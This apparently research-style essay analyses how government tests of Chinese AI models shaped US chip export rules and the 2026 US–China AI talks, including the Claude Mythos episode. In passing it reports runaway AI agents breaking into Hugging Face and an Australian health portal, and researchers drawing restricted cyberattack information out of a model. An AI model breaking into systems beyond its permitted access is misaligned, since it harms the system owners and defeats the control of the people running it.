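Special hardware could let a rival check a result while revealing much less about the model. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and produces a signed record of what it ran. It can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's weights, during the test and again when the model is in use. If the two hashes match, the model in use is the one that was tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this idea to safety benchmarks, so that an outsider can check a result without seeing the model.

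*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes devices that would hide a model's weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer, and release only the final score. Researchers have built a prototype of such a test with existing chips. But a prototype that works between cooperative partners may not be safe against an intelligence agency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that proof of a model's identity is one to four years away, and says it is unclear whether today's AI chips can be made secure enough. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that users have to trust whoever supplies the hardware. If Nvidia supplied it, Beijing would have to trust an American company with the proof.

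Zero-knowledge proofs could remove some of that dependence by showing that a computer carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data that went into it. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), such proofs still require far too much computing for models with tens of billions of parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes methods that use less computing to let a customer check that an untrusted server ran the model it was supposed to run.

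All these methods could prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but a rival would still have to decide what the score means. Hardware could certify both the 62.7% and the 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, and it could certify all of METR's runs without settling whether cheating should count. A rival would also want proof that the testers had brought out the model's full ability, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI.

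### Why draft agreements count chips instead

Because tests reveal so little about what a rival lacks, people who draft AI agreements tend to rely on computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, which Scher and colleagues admit could leak sensitive information.

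Counting chips also has weaknesses. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing power, so a limit on operations becomes looser over time, and Scher and colleagues would restrict some research for this reason. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer, without a new training run. The rule about 16 chips would also depend on tracking chips from the factory, because small sites are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis to show that outsiders could detect a hidden facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, and does not establish how small a facility would have to be to escape notice. It also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may stop verification before technical limits do.

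## How tests of Chinese models affected Washington's position

Between January 2025 and November 2026 the American government tested at least seven Chinese models. Over the same period it tightened its controls on AI chips, loosened them and tightened them again. Some of the strongest reactions came before the government had published any result, so it would be a mistake to attribute each decision to the test result that came before it.

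### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A month earlier, the company had said that the training run for V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million, far less than American companies were spending. Days after R1's release, the American chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its value in a single day, a record for the US stock market, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Government testers had results within a week, but the Commerce Department did not release them for months, so the public alarm was based on DeepSeek's own claims, public benchmarks and Nvidia's share price.

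Scores published much later suggest why R1 looked so strong. CAISI (2025) listed R1 beside newer models in its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. R1 scored 87.5% on a broad multiple-choice exam, about two points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than six months after R1. An official who saw only the exam results would have thought the two countries were level. But R1 completed only 17% of one set of hacking tasks, against 74% for GPT-5, and 25% of a set of software repairs, against 63%.

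Chip policy then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. In July it told Nvidia it would grant them. At the end of September CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek's models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as proof that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign models was dangerous. On 8 December Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government got a quarter of the revenue.

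Four days later, CAISI published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model so far. The model was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and solved the same 40% of the hacking tasks. The H200 decision came too early to be a response to this report. It might have been a response to the September one, since a government that thinks its rival is well behind may see little danger in selling it chips. But the same lag can also support refusing to sell, if a chip shortage is keeping the rival behind.

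The reassuring results also did not make Washington more interested in international rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that the administration continued to push back against global AI governance at the United Nations and elsewhere (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). Bargaining theory would predict this from a country confident of its lead. However, Kratsios was describing existing policy, and he was talking mainly about foreign rules for American companies.

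### How CAISI got to eight months

In its next major result, on 1 May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind leading US models. DeepSeek's own report had implied a gap of two months. Two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, were private, though CAISI calls the puzzles "semi-private" because a few outside organisations may have seen them.

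The five fields count equally, so a benchmark carries more weight when its field contains fewer of them. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, which counts for a fifth of the total, while three mathematics benchmarks share a fifth. The shares below are approximate because the full calculation also uses older benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Private? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Share of weight |
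|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | No | 32% | 71% | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Semi-private | 46% | 79% | 20% |
| PortBench | Yes | 44% | 78% | 10% |
| Average of the other six | No | 88% | 92% | 50% |

The Chinese model was only four points behind on average on six of the nine benchmarks. The other three, where it was more than 30 points behind, carry about half the weight. A critic who suspects CAISI of a political agenda, as The Decoder did, could point to this weighting. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a sample of the puzzles, and notes that its scores on the software-repair benchmark tend to be lower than other testers'.

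There is a good defence of the weighting, however. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, scored at least 90% on all three mathematics benchmarks, so they barely separate good models from excellent ones. CAISI had also chosen its benchmarks before it saw the results. The hacking puzzles were public, so leaked questions can't explain the whole difference between CAISI's estimate and DeepSeek's. Eight months also looks reasonable because Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months using a separate index.

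The same thing happened with GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, said its coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8 on PortBench. The report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so it probably came out after discussion had already shifted to Kimi K3.

No official appears to have publicly tied a policy change to the eight-month figure or the report on GLM-5.2, though confidential advice could have done so. These careful results drew much less public reaction than a company's product launch did in July.

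### The week of Kimi K3

The order of events in July 2026 matters, because the government's assessment arrived a week after the model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3, which tops Arena's coding ranking within hours |
| 17 July | Press reports carry David Sacks's warning about losing the AI race |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Chinese developers of illicit distillation |
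| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI publish their joint assessment |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the weights |

*Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had run AI policy at the White House and still advised the president, said the model showed "how you lose the AI race". He was complaining about American regulation. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) says that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. It also quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, an analyst at a Washington think tank, who doubted that "anybody truly knows what's going on".

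The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that Kratsios suggested on 22 July that Moonshot had evaded controls on Nvidia chips, and that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau was investigating the company's chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", as was adding Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell them. Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI* places Bessent's remarks at the start of the panic.

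The joint assessment could not have caused the accusation of 22 July, and it didn't settle whether the gap was now weeks. It covered only cyber skills and did not give the lag in months. UK AISI and CAISI based their overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which made that estimate less certain than their estimates for other models. The leading American models averaged 76% on that benchmark, against 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

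Outsiders estimated the general gap at months rather than weeks. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the model at least four months behind, with a best guess of six, and noted that its unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If that is right, Kimi K3 was roughly what anyone following the trend should have expected that summer.

The assessment did give analysts an answer to Moonshot's claims. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, a fellow at the council, cited it on 31 July to dispute the claim that Kimi K3 was comparable to Anthropic's Claude Fable. But in October, El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, still described Kimi K3 as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model.

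Sacks sounded much calmer later in July, when he wrote that "The Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that Trump's light-touch approach to regulation was working. He had earlier used the same model as a sign that America could lose. Both times he concluded that the country should avoid more rules, so probably no test score would have changed his mind.

#### Copying as an explanation

White House officials said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's best model. That claim made a strong Chinese result much less awkward for Washington. The result would be evidence that China could keep up whatever the United States did if Moonshot had achieved it independently. But if Moonshot had relied on distillation, Washington could hope to restore its lead by cutting off access to American models, without offering Beijing anything.

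Researchers doubted that copying was the whole explanation. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind, who thought distillation alone could not explain the results. The blogger thezvi thought distillation was clearly involved but far from the full explanation.

The campaign against distillation also began before Kimi K3. Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distillation earlier in 2026. It had a commercial reason as well as a security one, because these companies were selling cheaper alternatives to its models. Kimi K3 probably made officials more willing to listen to an argument Anthropic had already made.

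The low price of Chinese models also made it hard for Washington to act. When Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build a website for an invented coffee shop, most of them produced a fully working site. The site cost $11.91 to build with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. One San Francisco start-up cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. In July a group of 179 start-ups asked the administration not to ban foreign models, and in mid-October a ban was still only a possibility. A test showing that a Chinese model is six months behind does little to weaken this opposition, because the start-ups have accepted a weaker model for a lower price.

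### The November chip rule

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued its strictest response so far. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries, which the existing controls on physical shipments did not fully prevent. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the Biden administration's system of country tiers.

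The Chinese model Kimi K3 is a plausible cause of the new chip export rule. In July, Dylan Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cited the model to argue that chip rentals abroad made part of the export controls pointless. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also threatened sanctions in July.

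But lawyers called the rule "long-awaited", so it can't have been only a reaction to one model. A scandal may also have affected its timing. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Officials could hardly have drafted rules for linked data centres and five new countries in four days, though they could have brought forward the announcement. Kimi K3 most likely added urgency to an existing plan. Even then, officials would have been responding more to suspicions about the chips Moonshot had used than to the model's test score.

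The rule may be useful in later negotiations. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the department will review applications case by case. Washington can therefore grant licences if Beijing offers something in return, which would be harder under an outright ban.

Policy also affects the gap that testers measure. In late November Ahmed linked export controls and the crackdown on distillation to a possible widening of the Chinese lag to nine months. The new rule was then 11 days old and gave existing arrangements 90 days to comply, so any widening by late November must have had earlier causes.

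Chip controls may have made Chinese models easier to test. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, thinks Chinese companies publish their weights partly because they lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. If he is right, the chip shortage is one reason the American government knows so much about Chinese models.

### How 3% and seven months can both be right

The gap of about 3% that China Daily reported in October 2026 was down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, and the newspaper did not explain how the analysts had calculated it. The same article cited Stanford University's AI Index, which had put the gap at 2.7% in March. Unless the gap more than tripled between March and May and then shrank again, the two sources used different measures.

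In earlier editions, Stanford took such percentages from Arena, where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with games. Suppose the best American model is rated 1,500 and the best Chinese model 1,460. The difference is 40 points, or 2.7%. Under the usual chess formula, the American model should win 1/(1 + 10^(−40/400)), or 56%, of the votes between them.

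If the best American rating has been rising by six points a month, the Chinese model is also almost seven months behind. As with Epoch AI's index, the percentage gap depends on an arbitrary zero point. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the gap would become 8%, but the share of votes and the lag would stay the same. The lag is more useful to a government that wants to know when its rival will reach a given level.

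The two kinds of figure may also reflect different tasks. Someone asking for a recipe or a short program may like both models' answers, even if only one of the models could break into a company's network. Arena's voters can therefore barely notice seven months of progress that is obvious to CAISI's testers.

Each side can therefore cite an accurate number that suits it. Chinese negotiators who want to be treated as equals can cite 3%, while Americans who want to wait can cite nine months. As in the example of A and B, a deal becomes harder if each side believes its own figure. Choosing the tasks together might help more than running another round of tests.

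### Whether any lead would be enough

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down by more, he argued, Chinese projects will overtake them. On this view, an eight-month lead allows a slowdown of at most eight months, and CAISI's results show how much of that lead remains.

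Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, argued in December 2026 that Washington doesn't use the number in this way. Several people she met there told her that the United States needed stricter controls to get far enough ahead to slow down comfortably. When she asked how far that was, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's essay doesn't give one either, since he wants the lead to be as large as possible. If a larger lead is always better, policymakers can't tell from its measured size when to stop racing.

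The public record largely supports her. Sacks said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. CAISI's figure of eight months falls within that range, but it could equally be used to argue for a pause of a few months. After two years of evaluations that put China behind, American politicians were still saying it was about to catch up.

Qian's explanation is that people who fear losing look beyond model scores for other Chinese advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it and electricity can't replace missing chips. Prominent researchers have moved back to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. She argues that such advantages would change little in the limited time a slowdown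 would last.

Her evidence comes from conversations on one trip, and people who talk to a visiting researcher may not be the ones who decide. Officials could also have a threshold and keep it secret, because announcing how large a lead they need would show a rival what to prevent. Some of the advantages she sets aside also matter in other negotiations. For example, a government bargaining over markets or technical standards has good reason to care how many companies use Chinese models, even if this doesn't affect who is ahead at the frontier.

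Officials may have left the threshold unspecified simply because they lacked the information to set one, rather than out of anxiety. They would have to know how long the necessary safety work would take and how much damage a brief Chinese lead could do. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either, and testing a Chinese model doesn't provide one.

### What an American slowdown would do to China

Amodei's budget also assumes that China would keep its pace while the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk, the newsletter that also carried Qian's essay, questioned this assumption in an estimate published in December 2026. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, buy training data more cheaply once American demand has moved on, and copy methods that others have shown to work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

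The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute calculates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the seven months that Epoch AI observes. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that China is six to seven months behind today and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States.

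The effect depends on how the slowdown works. Suppose American companies kept developing models but released each one six months later than planned. A seven-month lead might hardly change, rather than fall to one month, because Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer for each model they wanted to learn from. ChinaTalk doesn't count such a delay as slowing AI down, because the American companies' unreleased models would keep improving.

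The sixteenfold American advantage in computing power amounts to four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, halving the American total would shorten the 13-month lead by only about a quarter, or roughly three months.

The weakest part of the estimate is the 6.5 months for distillation, which rests on little evidence. American companies may already be closing this route. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut what distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning protects it less well in programming, where customers can still see the files it edits and the tests it runs. In the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, about 13 million of 16 million exchanges came from MiniMax, which was targeting programming skills.

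In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader. This points in the same direction, but the model also assumes that the follower learns a great deal from the leader. Repeated tests could provide some independent evidence. If distillation stayed blocked and the measured gap grew from seven months towards 13, the estimate would look much stronger, provided that the new chip controls hadn't caused the growth. If the gap stayed at seven months, it would probably mean that Chinese developers need American models less than ChinaTalk thinks.

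If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could slow down a little without China's agreement. That would improve its outside option, and Beijing could expect less in return for slowing down too. Washington has shown little sign of reasoning this way. El Financiero reported in October that neither government seemed ready to slow down, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some form of slowdown.

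## How Claude Mythos affected the US–China talks of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and refused to release it. The US government can download most of the Chinese models it worries about, but the Chinese government couldn't download Mythos, so it had to decide how much of the announcement to believe. Within six weeks the two governments had agreed to start talks on AI. By the end of November they had also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to the US government, reached an understanding about military AI. American officials credited Mythos with the agreement to start talks, but the two countries had been discussing AI on and off for more than two years.

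### What the two sides had agreed before Mythos

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts and senior security officials, while China sent political officials. According to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), the Chinese side refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its export controls on advanced chips. Four attendees gave a slightly milder account in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, saying that the Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit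 a capability as a trap.

Six months later, in Peru, the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes that the White House put this in a written statement and that China's official summary echoed it. Neither government had said it wanted a machine to make that decision, so both probably gave up little by making the promise.

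Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested. Even so, The Economist notes that Trump and Xi promised to cooperate on AI at their Busan meeting in October 2025, about six months before Mythos became publicly known.

### What Anthropic announced and what Beijing could check

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, across every major operating system and browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in an operating system called OpenBSD. These figures appear in Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, who add that reviewers had gone through only about 198 of the flaws by hand. (Claude, Anthropic's own model, largely wrote that part of their article, as a footnote admits.)

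Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of companies and agencies so that they could repair their software first. The group included Amazon, Apple, Google and the American and British governments. UK AISI could therefore test the model and report on it, but a Chinese institute could not.

Beijing could still check part of Anthropic's claim because OpenBSD's code is public. Once the maintainers had repaired the bug, Chinese engineers could confirm that it was real and as old as Anthropic said, but they could not tell how much people had helped the model or how often it had failed. The announcement resembled the earlier example of a state that demonstrates one flaw and withholds the other 199, except that it came from a company, which made it partly to get the flaws repaired.

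Anthropic gave up sales by holding the model back, which made the claim somewhat more believable. But calling a product too dangerous to sell is good publicity, so the lost sales were only weak evidence.

China seems to have believed the claim fairly quickly. According to The Economist, its state media were sceptical at first but then wrote of "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". Leaders of top Chinese laboratories had already been complaining about a lack of computing power, and some had said they might never catch up.

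#### The refused request

At a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and they refused. The meeting was part of unofficial talks hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Such talks often prepare the way for formal ones. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, says the exchange alarmed the White House National Security Council. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

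If they were right, the request shows that Beijing took the model seriously, but not what Beijing wanted it for. Access would have let Chinese engineers find security flaws in their own banks and power stations, but also look for flaws in American ones or train their own models on the model's answers.

*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) described the restricted release as an exclusive club meant to preserve American technological leadership. Li Yan, who works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Beijing think tank, concluded that China needed independent AI capabilities more urgently than before. In this reading, the American result was a reason for China to rely less on agreement with the United States.

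On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic then suspended them for everyone. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) lists two of the reported reasons for the ban: unauthorised Chinese access, and a warning from Amazon's chief executive that his researchers had got Fable 5 to give restricted information about cyberattacks. The European Union had received an offer of access to Mythos in early June and lost it within days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June, and that Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, was available to the public worldwide the next day.

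Beijing could then probably check much more. Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies from using its products, but Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says this doesn't seem to have stopped them. Chinese testers who got access to Fable 5 could have learned roughly what its public version could do, though not what Mythos could do without safeguards.

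By August, according to Bloomberg, Chinese officials were increasingly anxious that the United States might use Mythos against their country. They also questioned why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes. They had some reason to worry, since Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use the model in cyber operations against adversaries. Benchmark results could not reassure Chinese officials, because their doubts by then were about how the United States would use the model.

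### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump's spring visit to Beijing was planned before anyone connected it with Mythos, and the war with Iran delayed it until 14–15 May. A few days before the trip, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about reviving such a channel.

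At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* confirms this from the Chinese side. China also made commitments on American soybeans, energy and aircraft, according to Asia Times (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that a new trade board seemed to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which would exclude chips and AI.

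The dialogue was slow to start. In late July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two sides had still not set a date. Chinese officials were also asking about the agenda, partly to decide whom to send. The question was reasonable, since the two delegations at the earlier Geneva talks had prepared for different meetings.

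On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, set out conditions. The United States would have to prove that its AI companies followed the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussion. The two sides would also have to jointly distinguish real security threats from "mere technological competition". The account often signals official thinking, but its posts commit Beijing to less than a diplomatic note would.

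The two sides still held talks on AI three weeks later. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that this first dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade consultations. Nothing in the public record shows that Washington had met the conditions in the August post. Beijing may have dropped them, or may not have considered this first exchange substantive.

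Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House also said the two governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes a Chinese statement that still calls it AI.

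The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only Xi's more general remark that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

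| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | In a written American statement, which China's summary echoed |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To launch a government dialogue on AI | Confirmed by both sides, but still without a date in late July |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | In written statements by both sides, with no public definition of an incident |
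| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | In Bessent's spoken account, but in no written statement after the talks |

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions than the one in Peru, but it has less formal backing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding was missing from every written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The word "involved" is also broad enough that it arguably covers a general who approves a hundred machine-chosen targets in an hour.

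Earlier in November, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would have been the two governments' first detailed discussion of capability evaluations. No public report appears to confirm that the exchange took place or that the dialogue held its November session. It is also unclear whether the channel is running. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who now leads the Asia Society, said on Chinese state television that he understood it already was (陈, 2026, in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*), but neither government has described anyone using it.

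#### What each side gave up

The US administration, which had let Biden's dialogue with China lapse, became willing to talk. But it made no visible concession on chip restrictions, which China had raised in Geneva. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence.

If The Economist's account of Geneva is right, China conceded more than it might seem. In 2024 it refused to discuss safety until the chip controls were lifted, but in 2026 it discussed AI while the controls were getting stricter. Beijing may have cared less about American chips by then. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports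 his opinion that the country was probably many years behind.

Neither side agreed to limit training, admit inspectors, delay a model or share one. Mythos may have affected the two sides' willingness to talk, but their concessions were too small to show any effect on the terms.

### Why the two governments talked

The evidence only partly fits the idea that fear of a rival's lead drove the talks. If it did, China, which was behind, should have asked for the talks and offered something in return. The request for access to Mythos and the anxiety in August fit this. But the White House publicly proposed a channel before the May summit, and China added conditions at the end of August.

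Chinese commentators claimed in Asia Times (2026) that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at a conference in July. But the May agreement came before both that conference and Kimi K3. Trump also kept saying that the United States was far ahead, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks this confidence made him more willing to approve the talks.

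Alarm at a shared danger better explains why the leading country moved. If that was the reason, both governments should have become more interested soon after April, and they should have talked about accidents and criminals rather than about who was ahead. Sullivan said in May that the administration's attitude had changed "in the past few weeks". Bessent, worried after meeting the heads of America's largest banks, privately advised the government to review new models before release. Before the September summit he named uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as reasons for a communication channel, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

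Still, "shared alarm" is how officials described their own motives, and it makes them look responsible. By November Bessent was describing the danger as mostly Chinese. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that America's best defence was for its own laboratories to stay at the frontier. The agreements also contain no measures specific to models like Mythos, such as a requirement to warn the other country before releasing one or to tell it about flaws in software that both use.

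The third possibility is that the talks would have happened without Mythos, because the two presidents were meeting anyway and wanted something to announce. That would explain why each of the three agreements of 2026 came out of a summit and the first dialogue was part of a trade negotiation. In September, AI was one item in a package that included better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The Busan promise to work together on AI shows that AI could get onto a summit agenda without Mythos.

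However, the calendar doesn't explain why an administration that had neglected the subject for a year suddenly wanted a channel, and the summer's incidents with runaway AI agents came too late to explain it. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal in June, but the company noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September. These incidents could have affected the channel's purpose, though. In the autumn, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent breaking into websites was a likely reason to use it.

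A military scare may also have made the Shenzhen understanding easier to reach, though nobody involved has said so. On 19 September CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo as nuclear material, and that an officer had discovered the mistake just in time. Chinese state television used the story to argue that military AI was dangerous.

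Mythos most likely led the White House to care about AI, which had been a minor item for a summit already planned. The summits then determined when the two sides made announcements, and the runaway agents influenced what they discussed. This account relies heavily on what American officials told reporters in May, and Chinese records might change it. If it is right, the evaluation result most clearly affected the country that produced it, much as the seismic data of 1959 changed the American position before the Soviet one.

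### When the leading side should negotiate

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On that view, a larger US lead might help, because a rival with no hope of winning has less to lose by accepting limits. McGuire still sees some use in talking now, to help both governments understand the risks. Former officials interviewed in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) added the less cooperative reason that talks would show Washington something of China's advances and vulnerabilities.

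Remler doubts that China is behind because it isn't interested in advanced AI. If Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and know it, Washington has something they want and can wait. The danger for Washington is giving that advantage away. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern of Beijing pleading that it is behind and getting easier terms, as many in Washington now think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. A test that puts China eight months behind could therefore help Chinese negotiators, who can cite it to argue that Washington should make the first sacrifice.

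China Books Review's *Before parity*, written shortly before the May summit, argues that a credible conversation about controlling AI will be impossible until China has comparable capabilities. The essay compares China to the Soviet Union, which rejected the Baruch Plan while only America had the bomb. Beijing might share this view. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner, and that the "unequal treaties" foreign powers imposed in the 19th century have left officials wary of any deal that might lock China into second place.

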